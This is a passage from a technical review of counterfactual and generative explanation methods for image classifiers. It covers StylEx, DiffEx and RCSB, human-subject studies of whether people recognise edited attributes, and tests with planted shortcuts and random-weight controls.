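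| Cats or dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

If people guess whenever they don't recognise the match, a score of s means they recognised it in a fraction 2s − 1 of the questions. For cats and dogs, that fraction is 87% with StylEx and 30% with the older ranking. For leaves, it is 83% and 82%.

A high score requires each coordinate to change the same thing in different pictures, and the six coordinates to change different things. Two coordinates that both enlarge the lips would be hard to tell apart, even if each were clear by itself. AttFind tends to leave out such near-duplicates, which may explain part of StylEx's lead. The study did not test AttFind on an ordinary generator, so its results don't show how much of the lead comes from the search and how much from training the generator with the classifier.

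Participants can also pass the test without knowing exactly what a coordinate changes. If one coordinate alters the eyes and the other the mouth, a participant can answer by noticing which part of the face changes, without knowing whether the eyes got larger, darker or rounder. A coordinate that always adds glasses and wrinkles together would also pass, even though it entangles two attributes.

People may recognise what a coordinate changes even when it has little influence on the classifier. They matched the older ranking's leaf coordinates almost as well as StylEx's, but changing the older ranking's coordinates flipped only 14.6% of the predictions, compared with 91.2% for StylEx's.

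### Naming the change

In the naming study, a different group of people watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Lang and colleagues used only the face and cat-or-dog classifiers because people are more likely to choose similar words for familiar things.

Everyone used the word "glasses" to describe one of the perceived-age coordinates. All but one of the StylEx coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, and only two coordinates had the same most common word. With the older ranking, fewer than half of the coordinates had a word that everyone used, and two pairs of coordinates had the same most common word.

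When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the naming study with 30 people in 2022, they found less agreement. A majority used the same word for eight of the ten coordinates. "Moustache" appeared in 93% of the descriptions of one coordinate, and "glasses", "eyebrow" and "ear" each appeared in 90% of the descriptions of others. They conclude that skin colour was the only coordinate without a majority word, but in their figures the most common word for one face coordinate, "tooth", appeared in only 30% of the descriptions.

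Counting words can understate agreement. For the skin coordinate, 37% of people wrote "bright" and 27% wrote "light", which probably meant the same thing. Counting can also overstate agreement, because people may name the same part of the face and still disagree about what happened to it. Nine in ten people mentioned the ears for one of the cat-or-dog coordinates, but no other word appeared in more than about 6% of the answers, so few people used the same word to say whether the ears drooped, stood up or changed shape. "Ears" is a fair answer to the question, but it doesn't specify which kind of ears makes the classifier answer "dog".

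The skin coordinate is probably the one that ranked first for perceived age. If so, one of the most influential coordinates for that classifier was also one of the hardest to name.

### New viewers and new generators

Van de Geijn and colleagues also repeated the matching study with another 30 people. The scores were 0.94 for perceived gender and 0.978 for perceived age, close to the original 0.96 and 0.983. The main difference was the viewers. The gender animations came from the rebuilt model, which used the original weights, and the age animations came from the supplementary material of Lang's team and covered four coordinates instead of six. The scores confirm that other people can recognise these coordinates, but they don't show whether a newly trained generator would have equally clear ones.

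Van der Vleuten and colleagues showed 54 people edits from their newly trained, lower-resolution models. They concluded that the attributes were distinct and that people could identify them "to a certain degree". Their study is a better test of the method because the coordinates were new, although the poorer image quality may have made the changes harder to see.

Each animation in Lang's user studies changed one coordinate, while the flip rates came from changing up to ten together. Image quality drops when many attributes change at once, so someone who can recognise each of ten changes separately may still be unable to pick them out of the combined image.

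### Does a label help?

StylEx finds a coordinate first and leaves people to name it. DiffEx, the method in *Explaining in Diffusion*, starts with a list of named attributes, such as "beak colour", generated by a vision-language model. It uses a diffusion model to edit each attribute into a set of photographs, then ranks the attributes by the classifier's response.

The study compared DiffEx with StylEx and with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, by asking 35 people about pictures of birds. For each attribute, participants saw an original picture, an edited one and a third that illustrated the explanation method. They then chose which of four options, such as feather texture, beak shape, beak colour and eye colour, best described the highlighted feature. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

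| Attribute | Grad-CAM | StylEx | DiffEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head colour | 59% | 91% | 97% |
| Beak shape | 50% | 85% | 91% |
| Feather texture | 35% | 82% | 91% |
| Throat colour | 56% | 79% | 88% |
| Eye colour | 47% | 74% | 82% |
| Crest | 36% | 68% | 88% |
| Beak colour | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| Upperparts colour | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Average | 53% | 76.5% | 88.4% |

The comparison strongly favours DiffEx because its viewers saw the attribute's name next to the edited picture, while StylEx viewers saw no name. DiffEx participants could answer by matching the label to one of the options, yet nearly 12% of their answers were still wrong, which is perhaps more surprising.

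The StylEx column may not measure StylEx very well either. Five of the eight attributes, including the crest and eye colour, are missing from the study's list of the bird features that StylEx found. Some of the "StylEx" pictures therefore probably show edits from another source, presented without a label. If so, the table compares three ways of presenting an edit. An unlabelled edit scored 23.5 percentage points higher than a heatmap, and adding the name raised the score by another 12 points.

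A separate study asked 50 people to rate DiffEx's edits from 1 to 5. They were told the intended change, such as beak colour, and asked how likely it was that the edited picture reflected it. The ratings averaged 3.39 for birds and 3.66 for faces. When asked whether anything else had changed, with 5 meaning that only the intended feature had, people gave average ratings of 3.16 and 3.20. These scores are close to the middle of the scale, even though the participants knew what to look for, but *Explaining in Diffusion* interprets them as success. The supplement also shows edits that failed outright, such as attempts to add a mole, a nose ring or large earlobes.

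### Finding a known bias

None of these tasks required participants to learn anything about the classifier. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of earlier studies that asked people to identify a property such as smiling from a series of edited images. In their own study, they asked people which features a classifier relied on, and they could check the answers because they had built the biases into its training images.

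The images show two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky's movable legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards, but in some pictures the legs are too close to the middle to tell which animal it is. In those pictures, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour can help the classifier tell them apart. Block shape also correlates with the class, but it adds no information when the legs are ambiguous. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

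Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which can turn an image into a latent code and turn the code back into exactly the same image. The classifier's logit is w·z + b, so adding a multiple of w to the code z gives a counterfactual. Each participant saw one of three explanations:

- rows of counterfactuals that gradually turned one animal into the other
- highlighted image regions for "concepts" that a program had found inside the network
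- a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.

After video tutorials and comprehension tests, participants marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant to the system. Of the 240 participants, 192 gave valid answers. The table shows how often changing each feature flipped the classifier's prediction, followed by the share of correct answers in two of the groups.

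| Feature | Predictions flipped | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.6% for bending | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant, so counterfactuals had no clear overall advantage over a grid of sorted pictures. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which many missed in the grid. People given concept explanations scored much lower, at about 32%, whereas random answers would score 50% and marking every feature as relevant would score 60%.

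Counterfactuals misled some people about the background. Its colour shifted slightly along the rows, by 0.045 on a scale where leg position moved by 0.662. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned this shift, and 12 of them wrongly took it as a sign that the background was relevant to the classifier. An edit that changes several features along with the score can lead people to make the same mistake.

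People also struggled to reason about tendencies. Many expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, and rejected colour because they had seen blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

Even with artificial data, it is debatable which answers should count as correct. Changing the animal's posture by bending it moved the logit by a median of 0.605, slightly more than the 0.577 for changing the block shape. Sixt and colleagues still count shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, because changing the shape moved the logit in a fairly consistent direction, while bending could move it either way. A participant who marked posture as relevant was therefore counted as wrong, but would have been right if relevance were judged by the size of the effect.

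The study does not test StyleSpace coordinates directly. Moving along w changes legs, colour and shape together, while a StylEx animation moves one coordinate at a time. Separate edits might help people ignore the background, particularly if they could see that changing it barely affected the score. But given the result for the sorted grid, any benefit from showing people coordinates should be measured against what they can learn from ordinary pictures and the classifier's predictions, a comparison Lang's studies did not make.

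### Predicting the classifier's answer

A person can know exactly what a coordinate changes and still be unable to predict the classification. Suppose they know that glasses lower the "young" logit by 1, and that a face is classified as young if the logit is above zero. A face with a logit of 2.5 without glasses drops to 1.5 with them and is still classified as young, but a face with a logit of 0.5 drops to −0.5 and is not. To tell these cases apart, the person also needs to know how the rest of the face affects the logit.

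*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a direct test of whether people can predict a classifier's answers. Participants study images with explanations and the classifier's predictions. They then predict its answers for new images shown without either, with the earlier examples still available. A control group does the same without ever seeing explanations. This group matters because people can learn a good deal from examples alone, as Sixt's sorted grid showed.

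The choice of test images also affects how well participants can score without using the explanations. The classifiers in *Explaining in Style* were at least 95% accurate, so a participant who always gave the true label would predict their output correctly about 95% of the time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) avoids this by choosing images so that the classifier is right on only half of them. Giving the true label then scores 50%, and anyone who does better must have learned something about the classifier's mistakes.

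Tests that ask people to predict a classifier's answers are demanding. Sixt and colleagues chose a different task partly because participants in an earlier study of heatmaps had predicted a network's answers with low accuracy. Asking people whether they would trust the classifier is not an easy substitute, because participants in Sixt's pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

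### When viewers have no words for the change

Few people could name the deposits and bleeding that a retinal coordinate may change, though most could name glasses or a moustache. Lang and colleagues report a flip rate of 100% for the retinal classifier, but they left retinal images out of both user studies, so they did not measure how well lay people or experts recognise the changes. They identified the top retinal coordinates by comparing the edits with known signs of disease.

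Matching would be easier to extend to scans because it requires no vocabulary. In Lang and colleagues' study, participants matched the leaf coordinates well without being asked to name them. Vocabulary may matter in the other kind of test. In the bird results, "upperparts colour" had the lowest score for unlabelled edits, perhaps because some participants did not know that birdwatchers use "upperparts" for the back and wings.

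On retinal scans, agreement among lay viewers could also be misleading. They might all write "white spot" both for a coordinate that adds hard exudates (deposits leaked from blood vessels) and for one that adds cotton wool spots (small areas of nerve damage), which an eye specialist would want to keep apart. Specialists might instead use two names for the same thing, such as "cotton wool spots" and "soft exudates", and a simple word count would treat these as a disagreement.

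DiffEx gets its specialist vocabulary from the language model. Its retinal list includes haemorrhages at different depths, macular holes and drusen (small deposits under the retina). But the highest-ranked entry is "glaucoma", a disease that can change how a scan looks in several ways. A doctor who learns that adding "glaucoma" raised the score still has to work out what the editing model changed. The ratings of edit quality covered only faces and birds, so they don't show whether a specialist would accept the retinal edits as examples of the named conditions.

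DiffEx, like other methods that start from a list of names, can miss relevant features, especially in specialised fields, as *Explaining in Diffusion* acknowledges. StylEx can find an unlisted feature if the generator can draw it, but someone with the right training then has to identify it from the animations.

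## Does a coordinate show what the classifier uses or what the generator can draw?

A specialist who correctly names the change in an animation has described what the generator drew, but the classifier may not use that feature, because a coordinate's measured influence depends on both networks. The generator determines which features can appear in an edit and which others appear with them, and the classifier can respond only to the resulting image.

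### Features the generator cannot draw

If the generator never draws a feature, no coordinate can show that the classifier uses it, as with the ordinary retinal generator that produced only healthy eyes. The problem is harder to notice when the generator draws a feature only partly. Suppose a smile classifier also responds to a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and its logit rises steadily by 4 as the tag goes from transparent to opaque. If the generator draws tags only up to 10% opacity, the tag's coordinate can raise the logit by at most 0.4. A coordinate for redder lips that raises it by 0.8 would rank higher, even though the tag matters far more in real photographs. Rebuilding a few photographs that have opaque tags would reveal the problem, because the tags would come out faint.

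*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) cites missing objects, visual artefacts and inherited biases as reasons not to generate images. The paper explains a classifier that labels photographs as private or public. The classifier's input is an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the image, so the program can subtract the direction for a concept such as "license" from the embedding and score the result. This avoids the generator's errors, but it doesn't work for a classifier that takes pixels as input, and it gives the reader no edited picture to check.

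A generator can also add things to an image that the classifier never saw in training, and the classifier's response to them is poor evidence of how it normally decides. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, point out that Stable Diffusion learned from 5 billion images, while a typical ImageNet classifier learned from about 1 million. Sobieski and colleagues use a generator trained on the same data as the classifier. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, in *V-CECE*, avoid such a generator because they argue that it picks up the same statistical biases as the classifier and makes the counterfactuals look better than they should.

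If nearly every smiling face in the training data has an opaque tag, a generator trained on that data may add the tag whenever it draws a smile, so the edit can't show whether the classifier uses the smile or the tag. A generator trained on other data can separate the two more easily but may add unfamiliar details. For ranking coordinates, the first problem seems worse because it hides the shortcuts that people most want to find.

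### When one coordinate changes two features

Suppose one coordinate adds glasses and makes the hair greyer. Glasses don't affect an age classifier's output, but its logit for "old" rises by 2 when hair goes from dark to fully grey. The coordinate takes the hair 80% of the way, so its influence is 1.6. Someone watching an animation of the change may well notice the glasses first and conclude that the classifier uses them.

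A mask can separate the two features. If s is the original code and s′ the edited one, the program takes the pixels inside a region from the edited image and all the others from the unedited image:

x_R = R · G(s′) + (1 − R) · G(s)

where R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. With one mask for the eyes and one for the hair, this gives the four images in the table. The last column is for a different classifier, which responds to grey hair only on people who wear glasses.

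| Image | Change in logit if only hair matters | Change in logit if hair matters only with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses only | 0 | 0 |
| Grey hair only | 1.6 | 0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For the first classifier, the hair mask is enough to answer the question. For the second, neither mask changes the logit by itself, so someone who tried the masks only separately would conclude that neither feature matters. The fourth image shows that the combination does. These tests take little extra computation because the program has already generated both images and needs only one more classifier query for each mask.

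Masks work badly when two features share pixels. The arms of the glasses run into the hair, and no mask can separate greyer hair from wavier hair. A second edit can help. Suppose another coordinate also adds glasses but takes the hair only 20% of the way to grey, and its influence is 0.4. If h is the effect of fully grey hair, g is the effect of glasses, and the two simply add up, then

0.8h + g = 1.6

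0.2h + g = 0.4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6h = 1.2, so h = 2 and g = 0. The calculation requires measuring how much each coordinate changes each feature, usually with an attribute classifier that makes its own errors. It fails if both coordinates change the hair and glasses in the same proportions, because the second equation then adds no information.

### Restricting the edit to a region

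Sobieski and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should change only a region chosen in advance, the mask. In their main example, an earlier method edited a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so readers can't tell from the picture which change mattered. Their own method, RCSB, adds noise inside the mask and fills it in again step by step, following the classifier's gradient, while the rest of the photograph stays the same.

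They tested RCSB on three pairs of ImageNet classes. In the basic version, the program chooses the region by adding up the classifier's integrated gradients within small square cells and keeping the cells with the highest totals. With a region covering 10% of the picture, the Fréchet Inception Distance for zebras and sorrel horses was 8.0, against 33.1 for the best earlier method. The comparison favours RCSB, as they acknowledge, because most of the pixels come straight from the original photograph.

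They also tried two kinds of region that did not depend on the classifier: the whole animal, outlined by a segmentation model, and a random shape paired with each photograph. The table gives the flip rates.

| Region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the classifier, 10% of the picture | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
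| Random shape, 10–20% of the picture | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% of the picture | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Sobieski and colleagues present the random shapes as a demanding test that RCSB passes. But if changing almost any region of moderate size can flip the prediction, a flip doesn't show that the classifier relied on that region in the original photograph. It shows only that a change there is enough. Location may still matter, because many of the random shapes must have covered part of the animal.

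This matters most when a person draws the region. In one example, editing either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to change the classifier's prediction to "tiger". An investigator who expects the classifier to rely on faces would outline the snout, see the prediction change and take this as confirmation, without learning that editing the paws would have worked too. Sobieski and colleagues propose region constraints partly to protect against confirmation bias, but they also warn that the results can make people overconfident. A red eye added to the jay's head might change the prediction only because of feathers already in the picture. A shortcut outside the region, such as the caption, also goes undetected because it stays unchanged.

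Choosing the regions before looking at any edits and testing other regions of the same size would both reduce this risk. The program can also divide the picture into a grid and apply a coordinate's edit to one cell at a time. The investigator can then see where the influence comes from without guessing first, although a feature that spans several cells may have little effect in any one of them.

### Errors in the rebuilt image

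The generator may change a photograph when it reconstructs it, before any edit. Suppose a photograph has a logit of 3.0 for "old", but the reconstruction loses some fine wrinkles and scores only 1.2. An edit then lowers the score to −0.3. The edit's effect is the drop of 1.5 between the two generated images, but this was measured on a face without those wrinkles. If the classifier would not have responded to the edit on the face with those wrinkles, the measured effect does not apply to the original photograph.

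One check is to add the change to the original photograph, giving x + G(s′) − G(s), and score the result. If the logit again falls by about 1.5, the missing wrinkles probably made little difference to the measurement. The check works better for changes of colour and texture than for changes of shape, because an edit that moves the jaw would leave traces of the old outline.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, see the separate encoder as part of the problem, since it may store different information from the information the classifier uses. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier itself as the encoder. It takes the classifier's internal features z = F(x), moves them straight across the boundary between two classes, and trains a generator to draw the result. One penalty compares each photograph with its reconstruction. Another is

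‖z − F(G(z))‖

which is small when the classifier finds the same features in the drawn image as the generator received. This is a useful test for any generator, because two images can look alike and still differ in the features that determine the score. But a classifier tends to discard details it doesn't need, so the generator has to invent some of what it draws.

### Giving the generator the classifier's answer

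StylEx adds a further risk because it appends the classifier's output to the latent code. Suppose one style value is 0.2e + 3c plus a constant, where e is a number from the encoder with a typical range of 1 and c is the supplied probability of "old". Going from a young face to an old one then changes the style value by 3 through c and by only 0.2 through e, so the value mostly reflects the class. During training, the generator can learn to use this value to draw whatever usually accompanies that class, such as wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. Changing the value will then have a large effect on the classifier's output even if the classifier uses only the wrinkles.

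The classifier loss can make this worse because it rewards the generator for reproducing the supplied score by any means, including a faint texture that people don't notice. Chowdhury and colleagues raise a related objection to conditioning on the classifier's output. They argue that the resulting counterfactuals don't correspond to the classifier's actual decision boundary. Their own design doesn't remove the risk, because the classifier's score is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, so a generator that receives all the features can compute the score.

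How often this happens in StylEx seems to be unknown. A quick check is to keep the encoder's 512 numbers fixed, change only the supplied score and look at the picture. If several features change at once, the score controls them as a group. Because the style maps are linear, a program can also calculate how far each style value moves when the score changes. A test that takes more compute is to train a second generator without the supplied score. If a coordinate for glasses no longer ranks highly there, the supplied score probably explains its high rank in the first generator.

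### Realistic images that fool the classifier

An edit can look natural and still change the prediction through details that people don't notice. Spanos and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion adding a bus-like blob to a street scene. The classifier may be responding only to the changed pixels, but a reader would conclude that it responds to buses.

When Chowdhury and colleagues trained Mirror-CFE with a common penalty on the pixel difference between the original and the counterfactual, the generator kept this penalty low by returning images that looked like the original, with barely visible noise that changed the class. They replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between the classifier's features, so that a large change in the features has to produce a visible change in the image.

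Using a generator reduces the problem. On Square, 96.1% of SCE's successful edits also flipped the second model that Bender and colleagues had trained to imitate the classifier, compared with 41.4% without the diffusion model that keeps the images realistic. They argue that the remaining failures come from small irregularities in the classifier's output that occur even among realistic images, so they also smooth the classifier's gradient.

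Moving a single StyleSpace coordinate gives a search much less freedom than moving thousands together. But AttFind picks the strongest of more than 18,000 edits, and a coordinate that reddens the lips may also alter the fine texture of the skin, which could be what changes the logit. If the effect remains after slightly blurring both the original and edited images, an invisible texture is a less likely cause. On a retinal scan, though, blurring could also remove the tiny deposits that a good classifier should use, so losing the effect is not enough reason to reject a coordinate.

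### Tests in which the right answer is known

The best way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to build a classifier that relies on a known feature. Bender and colleagues did this with Square, where the correct label depends only on the brightness of a small square, but the classifier learns to rely on the background, which fills far more of the picture. A faithful edit should therefore change the background.

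They scored this with a dominant rate, which divides how often the edits changed the dominant feature by how often that feature outweighs the competing one, so a faithful method should score about 100%. They ran a similar experiment on portraits in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. In the table, "flips both" is the share of all images on which the edit also changed the second model's prediction.

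| Method | Square: flips the classifier | Square: flips both | Square: dominant rate | Tagged portraits: flips the classifier | Tagged portraits: flips both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 88.5% | 11.0% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 8.8% | 7.4% | 57.5% | 8.5% |
| ACE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 19.0% |

DiME flipped almost a third of the predictions on Square, but its main edit was never to the background. Its edits therefore would not have shown a reader that the classifier relied on the background. On the tagged portraits, DiME's flip rate was nearly as high as SCE's, but only about one in eight of DiME's flips also changed the second model's prediction.

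The second-model test favours SCE, which itself searches with an imitation of the classifier. SCE's lead also varies with the task. When the classifier for the tagged portraits was a vision transformer, a different type of network, SCE flipped both models on about 42% of the images and ACE on 32%. On portraits without a tag, ACE did better, at 97% to SCE's 75%.

The dominant rate is worth measuring separately because an edit can pass both of the usual checks and still point to the wrong feature. In an ablation on Square, SCE without the steps that keep edits sparse still flipped every prediction, and 93.6% of those flips also changed the second model's prediction, but the dominant rate fell from 103.9% to 25.8%.

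### True and false counterfactuals

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compares methods for repairing classifiers that rely on shortcuts. The paper calls a counterfactual true if it changes the feature that defines the class, and false if it leaves that feature alone and changes a shortcut. For a face that is not smiling, a true counterfactual changes the mouth, while a false one makes the watermark in the corner more opaque.

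The names can confuse a reader who wants to understand the classifier. If a smile classifier relies on the watermark, the false counterfactual explains the classifier faithfully and is false only in that it doesn't show a real change in the smile.

Delzer and Bender sorted the edits automatically with an oracle, a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut. If the oracle still assigns the edited image to the original class, the counterfactual is false. An edit that changes both the mouth and the watermark counts as true because the person now smiles, so an edit labelled "true" can still be entangled.

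Their datasets were deliberately small, most with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in one class had the shortcut, compared with 2% in the other, which left only eight training images for each of the two rare combinations of class and shortcut. The classifiers performed very well on validation images with the same bias. On a test set that weights all four combinations equally, a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 50%.

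The repair worked much as in the DiDAE tests, with the oracle as the teacher. The program generated four counterfactuals per image with SCE and retrained only the last layer on the false ones. The table covers the symmetric datasets.

| Task and shortcut | Biased validation images | Four combinations weighted equally | The same, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, with background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
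| Smiling, with watermark opacity | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, with gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in a tissue scan, with hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |

The second column of figures is needed because planting a shortcut does not guarantee that the classifier uses it. The blond-hair classifier relied on gender much less than the smile classifier relied on the watermark, probably because gender is harder to recognise than a mark in the corner. Failing to report gender for the first classifier would therefore be a smaller error than missing the watermark for the second.

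The repairs are indirect evidence that SCE's edits were faithful, because training on edits to features that the classifiers ignored should have done little to remove the shortcuts. But the comparison did not include retraining on the same number of arbitrary edits, so part of the gain could come from training on more varied images.

The repair failed completely in one case, tissue scans in which only the tumour class was tied to one hospital. Accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the edits, some of which changed the cells and others the colour, but could not find out what was wrong. Although they had planted the shortcut themselves, nobody could say what the right edit for a particular scan should look like.

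The data may also contain shortcuts besides the planted one. Grouping heatmaps to find the classifiers' strategies showed that some groups of tissue scans shared a black bar across the image, which happened to occur only in healthy samples, and some groups of portraits shared a background colour. If a test accepts only the hospital as the correct shortcut, a search that reports the black bar would be marked wrong, although the classifier may well have used both.

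The artificial squares allow a more direct test because the images can be drawn without a learned generator, whose errors could affect the result. Delzer and Bender drew a new image for each combination of square and background brightness in a grid and recorded the classifier's output. On the symmetric version, the output depended almost entirely on the background.

These studies tested whole edited images. To test StyleSpace coordinates in a comparable way, one could train a StyleGAN2 on the tagged portraits and check whether AttFind gives its top rank to a channel for the tag. The fireboat test of DiDAE is similar, but the planted feature was one of DiDAE's own dictionary directions.

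### Control experiments

Controls can rule out some wrong explanations even when the correct one is unknown. The simplest control is to repeat the search with a classifier whose weights are random. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the classifier learned. Another control is to train the classifier on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey describe both as necessary but not sufficient checks for attribution methods, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

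Two studies have run the random-weight control on edited images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) edited a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, towards four classes while replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, from the last layer backwards. With the trained network, the edits moved towards the chosen bird. As more layers became random, the edits moved towards seemingly arbitrary targets, and then the image stopped changing because the penalty on change outweighed the classifier's signal. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* included a random network among seven classifiers to test the hypothesis that it would produce no meaningful changes. The paper's method changed the prediction without showing the intended class even for some of the trained classifiers.

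No one seems to have run the control on a ranking of StyleSpace coordinates, where it would be informative. A random network still responds to large changes in the picture, so a coordinate that darkens the whole image could rank highly for almost any network. Suppose this coordinate moves the trained classifier's logit by 0.8 standard deviations, measured across ordinary images, and the logits of ten random networks by 0.7 to 0.9, while a coordinate for glasses moves the trained logit by 0.6 and the random ones by 0.05. The glasses coordinate ranks lower but is much better evidence of something the classifier learned. With StylEx, each random classifier would also need its own generator, so the control would take a lot of compute.

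A more specific control retrains the classifier so that one feature no longer helps it. To test the grey-hair explanation, someone could randomly recolour the hair in the training photographs, so that hair colour no longer predicts age, and then show the same edited images to the original and retrained classifiers. If the coordinate's influence drops from 1.6 to 0.1, the original classifier was probably responding to hair colour. If it stays at 1.5, the explanation is probably wrong. Retraining can also change the classifier in other ways, so a third classifier, retrained on the original photographs, should show how much the influence varies from retraining alone. Delzer and Bender's oracle comes close to this control because it scores the same edits without having learned the shortcut, but they used it to sort whole images, not to test individual coordinates.

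The third control repeats the visible change with another generator. Spanos and colleagues used an unmodified Stable Diffusion model to add, remove or replace objects in driving scenes, and the edits changed the predictions of two convolutional classifiers in 84.8% to 88.9% of cases. They took the failures as a sign that these classifiers do not work with the same concepts as people. But image quality also fell as the number of edits grew, so some of the failures may have come from the generator. Repeating the edits with a second generator would help to show which ones did. No published test of StyleSpace coordinates seems to have done this.

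Even then, two generators can give different results because their edits to the same attribute differ. If grey hair from one raises the "old" logit by 1.6 and grey hair from the other leaves it unchanged, the first may have added wrinkles, or the second may have drawn a fashionable silver that the classifier does not associate with age. Photographs of the same people before and after dyeing their hair would help distinguish these explanations, much as Jeanneret and colleagues photographed a person with and without a frown.
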